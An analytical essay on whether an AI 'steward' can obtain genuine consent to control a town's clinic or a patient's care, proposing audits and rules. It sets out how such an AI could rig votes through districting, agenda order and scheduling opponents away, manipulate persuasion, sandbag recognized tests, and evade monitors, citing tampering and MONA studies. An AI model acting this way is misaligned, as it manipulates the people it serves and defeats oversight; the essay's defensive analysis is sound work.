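The vote of 294 to 1 can't settle who belonged to the group, because the dispute was about who should have been voting. It also doesn't show how many members would have wanted the mine if they could have prevented it, because a tribunal had ruled in 2015 that Queensland could grant the mining leases without their agreement. Someone who hated the mine could sensibly vote for compensation if she expected the mine to go ahead anyway. Similarly, if the steward told Ana's town that it would take over the clinic whatever the result, a vote for the best available terms would not be consent to the takeover.

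### How 25 people can outvote 56

If the steward can predict each vote and design the procedure, it can get its plan approved without threatening anyone. Suppose that 25 of the town's 81 adults support its plan for the clinic and 56 oppose it. The plan would lose a single town-wide ballot. The steward suggests dividing the town into nine districts of nine voters, with each district casting one vote. It puts five supporters in each of five districts, which the plan wins by 5 votes to 4. The other four districts oppose it 9 to 0. The plan passes by five districts to four, although only 31% of voters support it.

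If people were assigned to districts at random, the chance that 25 supporters would carry five districts would be about 1 in 130 million. Real districts usually have to follow streets or rivers, which limits what the steward can do, but it may not need a perfect map. Another layer of voting would help it further. If nine such towns voted on a regional plan, with each town's result decided by its districts, 125 supporters out of 729 voters (17%) could win.

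The steward could get its way even more easily with a panel. It could nominate nine supporters whose mix of ages, sexes and incomes matched the town's, even though their opinions didn't. Supporters would have a majority on only about 9.7% of randomly drawn panels of nine. But if the steward could find fault with each unfavourable panel and ask for another draw, it would have a slightly better than even chance of getting a favourable one within seven draws.

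It might also win by choosing the order of the questions. Suppose there are three options: give the steward authority over the clinic, let it advise, or change nothing. Now the voters fall into three equal groups:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Authority | Advice | No change |
| 27 | Advice | No change | Authority |
| 27 | No change | Authority | Advice |

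(The last group would rather not have the steward at all, but if it is going to be involved, they want it to be responsible for the results.)

The steward proposes that the town first choose between advice and no change. Advice wins by 54 votes to 27. The town then chooses between advice and authority, and authority wins by 54 to 27. The steward can truthfully report that two thirds of the town preferred its authority in the final vote, but no change would have beaten authority by the same margin in a direct vote. With these preferences, whichever option is introduced last wins, even though everyone votes honestly.

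The steward manages the town's medical appointments, so it can also influence who votes. In the original example, with 25 supporters and 56 opponents, it could schedule 32 opponents for appointments at a distant hospital on polling day and win by 25 votes to 24.

### Who chooses the voters, the question and the procedure

Someone other than the steward has to make these choices, but the steward could try to influence who that is. If the town votes on who should design the vote, someone has to design that vote too. The practical solution is to use electoral rules the town adopted before the steward arrived. These may be flawed, but nobody designed them to get this particular answer.

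If all the voters take part in a single ballot, district boundaries don't affect the result. Districts can have a good purpose, such as protecting an outlying village from losing its only nurse, so the town may want to require the districts' approval as well, but it shouldn't accept that in place of a majority of all the voters. A vote between each proposal and no change favours the present arrangement, but the town can always vote again, and it may struggle to recover a clinic it has given away.

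The amended rule keeps its earlier paragraphs and adds:

*No vote can give the steward authority over Ana's medical decisions or anyone else's. Each person decides about their own care under the terms above. The town decides only what its members cannot decide separately, and the steward may act on such a matter only with the town's consent.*

*An election officer independent of the steward chooses the voters, the question and the procedure, following rules the town adopted before the steward arrived. Everyone whose care the decision would substantially change may vote, including people outside the town. If a panel studies the question, the officer draws its members once, by public lot, and it can only advise. The steward may not propose voters, panel members, boundaries or the order of questions, and it may not arrange anyone's care so as to affect who votes.*

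*The vote is secret, and people can cast it from home or hospital. Opponents may organize, campaign and observe every stage. A proposal passes only if more than half of all eligible voters prefer it to no change, and a no must actually stop it. The consent lasts for a year. Nobody may claim the consent of people who are not yet born, and the steward may not use a vote to take away their chance to decide.*

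If approval requires a share of eligible voters rather than of votes cast, the steward gains nothing by keeping opponents from voting. A town could still follow all these rules and approve a bad proposal as readily as a good one.

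## Test whether a yes still distinguishes good proposals from bad

Ana, too, could approve a bad proposal even if everyone followed the rule. The rule limits how the steward may get her yes, but nobody has checked whether she would still refuse a proposal that was bad for her. If she would agree to anything the steward proposed, her care would depend entirely on what the steward chose to propose.

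### The any-belief criterion

In *Hacking humans*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) separates three worries about an AI "hacking" a person. It might get her to do one particular thing, change what she values, or overwhelm her independence. When a commenter asked whether an AI would differ much from a very charismatic human, Armstrong replied that people judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work. A quiet twenty-minute chat is fine, but keeping someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message is brainwashing. An AI might achieve with the quiet chat what humans can achieve only by brainwashing.

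The commenter then asked when this would be bad. Armstrong's formal answer was that if an AI can convince any human of any belief while respecting some condition, that condition isn't enough to constrain the AI's power, and the process probably doesn't track the truth.

A good teacher can convince almost any student that there is no largest prime number. This doesn't make her dangerous, because she has to use a valid proof, and however persuasive she is, there is no valid proof of the opposite. Having to be truthful in conversation might not constrain the steward in the same way.

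The same criterion applies to consent, with proposals in place of beliefs. If the steward could, without breaking Ana's rule, get her to agree to its authority over her care, to a version that paid its developer a tenth of her savings, and to another that stopped her from seeing her own doctor, the rule would not protect her from any of the three.

A reviewer would also learn nothing from her yes. *On self deception* describes a reader who expects a book to contain compelling evidence for Zoroastrianism whether or not the religion is true. Finding the evidence gives him no reason to change his mind, since he would have found it either way.

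The test matters even though Ana is entitled to make bad decisions, because that right means something only if her answer depends on what she is choosing. If the steward could get her to agree to every proposal, the steward would be making the decisions. A failed test would therefore discredit the consent procedure rather than Ana.

Failing the test is decisive, because it shows that a yes obtained this way is no evidence for the proposal, however proper the procedure looked. Passing is much weaker evidence that the rule works. Armstrong notes that his criterion is sufficient, but not necessary, to show that a condition doesn't constrain an AI. For example, Ana's rule would pass the any-belief test if no steward could persuade anyone to drink bleach, but it might still fail to constrain the steward, because the steward needs only a yes to one proposal.

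### What a yes shows, in numbers

Call a proposal suitable if it serves Ana well by her own values. Suppose that half of all proposals are suitable, and that with an ordinary asker she accepts 90% of the suitable ones and 20% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a proposal she has accepted is suitable is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

Her yes has raised the chance from 50% to 82%. Now suppose a skilled asker gets her to accept 98% of suitable proposals and 95% of unsuitable ones. The chance becomes

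(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%,

so her yes tells a reviewer almost nothing. Her refusals also become less informative. A proposal that she refuses has an 11% chance of being suitable with the ordinary asker and a 29% chance with the skilled one.

The skilled asker could still claim to be more helpful, because out of 1,000 proposals Ana accepts 490 suitable ones, compared with 450 from the ordinary asker. But she also accepts 475 unsuitable ones instead of 100. If she gains one point from each suitable proposal she accepts and loses three from each unsuitable one, she gains 150 points overall with the ordinary asker and loses 935 with the skilled one, which leaves her worse off than if nobody had asked.

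Good results don't prove that her consent is working either. If 95% of the steward's proposals were suitable, about 95% of those she accepted would be suitable too, even with the skilled asker. Ana would do well because the steward rarely proposed anything bad. Her consent would hardly protect her if a later version proposed worse things.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, identify the same mistake in research on overseeing AI. They imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI tells him. He would be right most of the time, because current models are mostly truthful, but he would not be overseeing anything. They therefore measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is

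log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

The same calculation with Ana's chances of saying yes gives 1.50 for the ordinary asker and 0.03 for the skilled one. A score of zero would mean the steward was as likely to get a yes to a bad proposal as to a good one.

### How to audit a consent procedure

To estimate these rates, an auditor needs some proposals that are known to be bad. Trying them on Ana would be risky, so the auditor could recruit volunteers who have had their own stewards for years. The volunteers would agree in advance to hear some false proposals, none of which would take effect.

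The auditor can make a bad proposal by changing one term of a good one. Suppose a volunteer wrote, before she had a steward, that she would want cancer treatment to continue as long as it might help. One version of the proposal respects this, and the other lets the steward stop treatment at the first relapse. If people like her accept both versions equally often, their answers depend on something other than the terms.

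*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used a similar comparison to expose hidden influence. The researchers trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. They arranged the data so that using nationality would improve the model's score. The model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The monitor detected almost none of this, but the model's performance collapsed when the researchers changed only the nationality in each application.

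An auditor could also keep the proposal the same but switch which answer benefits the steward. If volunteers' answers shifted with the steward's interest, the steward would be steering them, even if nobody could find the manipulation in the transcript.

The auditor must also check that the steward knows a proposal is bad, because otherwise it may simply be mistaken. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this by first asking a model neutrally what a customer is owed, and scoring it for deception only if it answers correctly. The paper then records whether the model lies to a simulated customer, whether the customer notices, and whether the model withholds what it owes. An audit of consent should count acceptances of bad proposals as well as lies, because the steward could win those acceptances with true statements alone.

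The auditor can also have independent parties argue for and against each proposal, and see how much the answers change. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared several such arrangements, using a small language model as the judge and 100 school mathematics questions. Debate between two AIs favoured true answers most. Letting the judge question a single AI adviser gave worse results than having the judge answer alone. Ana may question the steward, so it matters that her rule also lets an opponent reply. But the experiment was small, and the AIs argued for false answers only because the researchers told them to. Also, a decision to hand over one's medical care can't be checked against an answer key, as the mathematics questions could.

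The rule already leaves the order of the two cases to a coin toss, which gives the auditor another check. Suppose that 62% of volunteers agree when they hear the case in favor first and 38% agree when they hear it second. The order would then determine the answer for at least 24% of them. If the order doesn't affect the answers, the result is harder to interpret, because the volunteers might have settled views or the steward might have influenced everyone before the coin toss.

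So the auditor also needs answers from people no steward has reached. This invented example again assumes that half the proposals are suitable.

| Who answers | Accept a suitable proposal | Accept an unsuitable one | Chance that an accepted proposal is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a steward | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| People whose steward has taught them well | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| People whose steward has learned to persuade them | 95% | 90% | 51% |

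The auditor can't tell teaching from persuasion just by seeing that people with stewards agree more often. She also needs to see how they respond to bad proposals, which good teaching makes people more likely to refuse. Comparing people with and without stewards is fair only if stewards are assigned at random, because people who choose to have one may already be more willing to hand things over. Random assignment would make some people wait for a service they want. Once almost everyone has a steward, or hears about stewards from friends who do, the auditor may have nobody left to compare them with.

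She can't avoid this work by asking people whether they are satisfied. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, make their value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand showing a severe risk of distorted beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers measured potential harm and seldom knew what happened to users afterward. They also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone.

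### When the steward recognizes the test

The steward knows which proposals it would make, so one written by an auditor may look unfamiliar. The steward could then argue half-heartedly for the auditor's bad proposals and save its full skill for the real request. As with the randomly drawn quiz questions, the auditor should keep the steward from predicting which proposals are tests. But a capable steward might notice small signs, such as a volunteer who seems too relaxed about a permanent decision.

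A steward that doesn't recognize the test might still pass if it misbehaves only rarely. If volunteers refuse all 20 bad proposals in a test, the true acceptance rate for bad proposals could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If the steward's manipulation works in only one conversation in a thousand, a test of 100 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one where it works.

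The steward might also influence the auditors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robotic claw that researchers trained using human approval. Its judges saw it from only one angle, so it learned to move between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping something. Auditors who see only transcripts have a similarly limited view. They may also have stewards of their own, which could have spent years teaching them what a good request sounds like. Replacing human auditors with AI brings a different danger, because systems trained together can learn to cooperate against the test.

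### Decoupled approval

An audit looks for bad influence after the steward has learned it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried to remove the reason for learning it. They wanted, for example, to stop a personal assistant from raising its user's satisfaction ratings by making her easier to satisfy.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that score well. If an action distorts the score, the system learns to distort it. Under decoupled approval, the system picks two actions independently at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. It learns only from the rating, so an action that distorts the supervisor's judgment isn't reinforced for doing so.

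Suppose the steward can explain a treatment honestly, which Ana would rate at 6, or soothe her, which she would rate at 2. Soothing also lifts her mood, which adds 10 points to whatever she rates next. Under ordinary training, honesty scores 6 and soothing 12, so the steward learns to soothe her. Under decoupled approval, if the steward soothes her half the time, her mood adds an average of 5 points to both options. Honesty then scores 11 and soothing 7, so the steward learns to be honest.

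Uesato and colleagues proved that this works under certain assumptions, then tested it in a simulated 3D world. A system had to collect apples, but it could also push the blocks that recorded its score.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of each action, without decoupling | 18% or 26% | 13.4 or 9.5 |
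| Decoupled approval | 6% or 12% | 13.7 or 11.9 |
| Scores that the system could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The second and third rows give results for two learning algorithms. Most of the improvement came from rewarding each action immediately based on approval, which removed the incentive to set up later tampering. Decoupling reduced tampering further.

The researchers also tried to detect and penalize tampering. Their detector caught every case when they tested it on a separate system. But when they trained a new system against the detector, it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Training stewards to pass consent audits could likewise produce stewards that the audits no longer catch.

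The proof assumes that the supervisor rates actions accurately, including their long-term effects, and that tampering changes all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues think the second assumption is too strong for many real situations. They call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises its own rating. Persuasion usually works this way, since a speech in favour of the steward's authority makes Ana approve of that authority in particular.

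In the example, suppose that soothing Ana adds 10 points only to her rating of being soothed. If the steward soothes her a fraction *p* of the time, honesty scores 6 and soothing scores

2 + 10*p*.

Soothing does better than honesty once *p* exceeds 0.4, and the steward then learns to soothe more. If the steward starts by soothing her only occasionally, decoupling still favours honesty. The researchers suspect their method may still work in such cases but did not prove it.

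In *MONA*, a related approach from Google DeepMind, an overseer judges each step by how useful it seems likely to be later, and the system never learns from the actual outcomes. This training would not reward a steward for letting Ana lose her doctor so that she would say yes eight years later, but it would still reward making the overseer think well of the steward's next step. Developers could also give the steward aims in other ways that make it plan further ahead. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how decisions turned out, the hidden use of nationality returned.

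The method makes the AI less capable. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made against a Go champion in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Ana might similarly miss a treatment plan whose value no doctor could yet see.

The results also depend on who gives the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid world where a system is meant to push a box into a hole under a camera, but can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. In the original results, a system with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one with an ideal overseer never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples, the system in the best run still never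 cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath used little training, so more might help, but a system that mostly fails is weak evidence that the method is safe.

None of these experiments involved persuading a person. They give developers reasons to avoid rewarding a steward for Ana's approval, but a reviewer can't infer from the training method alone that her yes distinguishes good proposals from bad.

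### What to do when no test can be trusted

A drafter could set limits that consent can't waive. The rule already contains one, since Ana can end the steward's authority even if she has promised not to. Such a limit can be justified without the seemingly insulting implication that she can't decide for herself. Rees and Ichikawa argue in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs* that predatory relationships between professors and students, or employers and employees, can be wrong even when the less powerful person consents. By the same reasoning, the steward could do wrong by accepting an authority that Ana was fully able to offer.

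Universities limit relationships between professors and students, partly because students find it hard to refuse. *Problematising consent* (2025) reports that abuses remain pervasive despite stricter policies, so limits also need enforcement. jefftk's *Consent Isn't Always Enough* notes that stricter norms also prevent some loving relationships. Likewise, some patients would have thrived under a steward they could never dismiss.

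The drafter can't forbid consent between unequals, because that would rule out most consent. In a University of Oxford (2026) podcast about consent to sex in unjust circumstances, the interviewer remarks that such circumstances are "the circumstances pretty much of the world". Ana and her surgeon are unequal too. The limits should instead cover terms that would leave her with no remedy if her yes turned out to be worthless.

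Another response is to permit only reversible acts. If the steward orders the wrong cream, Ana can stop using it. But most surgery is irreversible, and so are many of the effects of not operating. If the steward had to leave a growing tumour alone until Ana got round to her messages, she could lose the chance of a cure. So the rule should let it quickly prepare an irreversible treatment and propose it to her, or to whoever decides for her.

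The drafter could also forbid the steward to ask for authority and leave Ana to raise the idea. The steward then couldn't use a direct request to manipulate her, although it might still influence what she thought of raising. The ban would mainly hurt people who would gladly have said yes but never learned that they could have help. In the earlier example with the skilled asker, a complete ban on asking would prevent 475 bad agreements and 490 good ones. Whether that is justified depends on how bad the bad agreements are and whether patients could still get ordinary advice.

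In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar tentatively suggests reducing the difference in power through "a full commitment to egalitarianism" and joint decisions. He leaves open how people who start out unequal could work out a fair way to decide jointly.

A commenter on *Consent across power differentials* argues that someone with a duty to care for a weaker person may have to abandon that duty to give up their power. A parent who stops knowing more than a toddler, or stops being able to pick him up, can't keep him out of the road. The same commenter proposes that a superintelligence build an accurate model of him, make the model as powerful as itself, and negotiate with it as an equal. But the superintelligence would then have built both negotiators, and the model would be another idealized self.

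Other comments suggest smaller changes. One recommends that the stronger party stay ignorant of much of what the weaker one does, since not knowing is easier than resisting the urge to meddle. The steward could keep Ana's prescriptions without knowing on which days she is unable to refuse. But it might then miss an early sign of depression that she would have wanted it to notice. Another comment describes a boss who dates an employee, and whose power over her career affects the relationship. To prevent this, the developer could have one system keep Ana's records and another handle her appointments, with neither able to use the other's information to win her agreement. This would probably make her care slower and more expensive.

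Another proposal in the comments is that an AI give a person more options and teach her to use them, though its author admits this might still look patronizing. For Ana, the proposal could mean having her own adviser, human or AI, examine whatever the steward proposes. An AI adviser would help most with complicated proposals, but Ana would have to trust it too, and it might have learned the same persuasive habits as the steward.

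These costs vary with what the steward wants to do, so the drafter needn't apply the strictest response to everything. The amended rule keeps its earlier paragraphs, except that a chance to stop an irreversible act is no longer enough, and adds:

*Before a steward may seek this authority, an independent auditor tests the procedure on volunteers, including some who have never had a steward. The auditor includes proposals that are bad by the volunteers' own values, and decides before the test how often they must refuse these. If they do not, no yes obtained through the procedure counts. Passing the test relaxes no other term. Nobody may train a steward on the results, and the auditor may not rely on the kind of steward under test.*

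*Ana cannot waive the independence of the people who protect her answer. Each act that cannot be undone needs its own agreement, from her or from whoever decides for her. She may have an adviser whom neither the steward nor its developer controls. The steward may use her records to care for her, but the records must not be available to any system that argues for its authority.*

A steward that would have served Ana well may have to wait years for its audit. In the meantime, she can ask it for advice and make the decisions herself.
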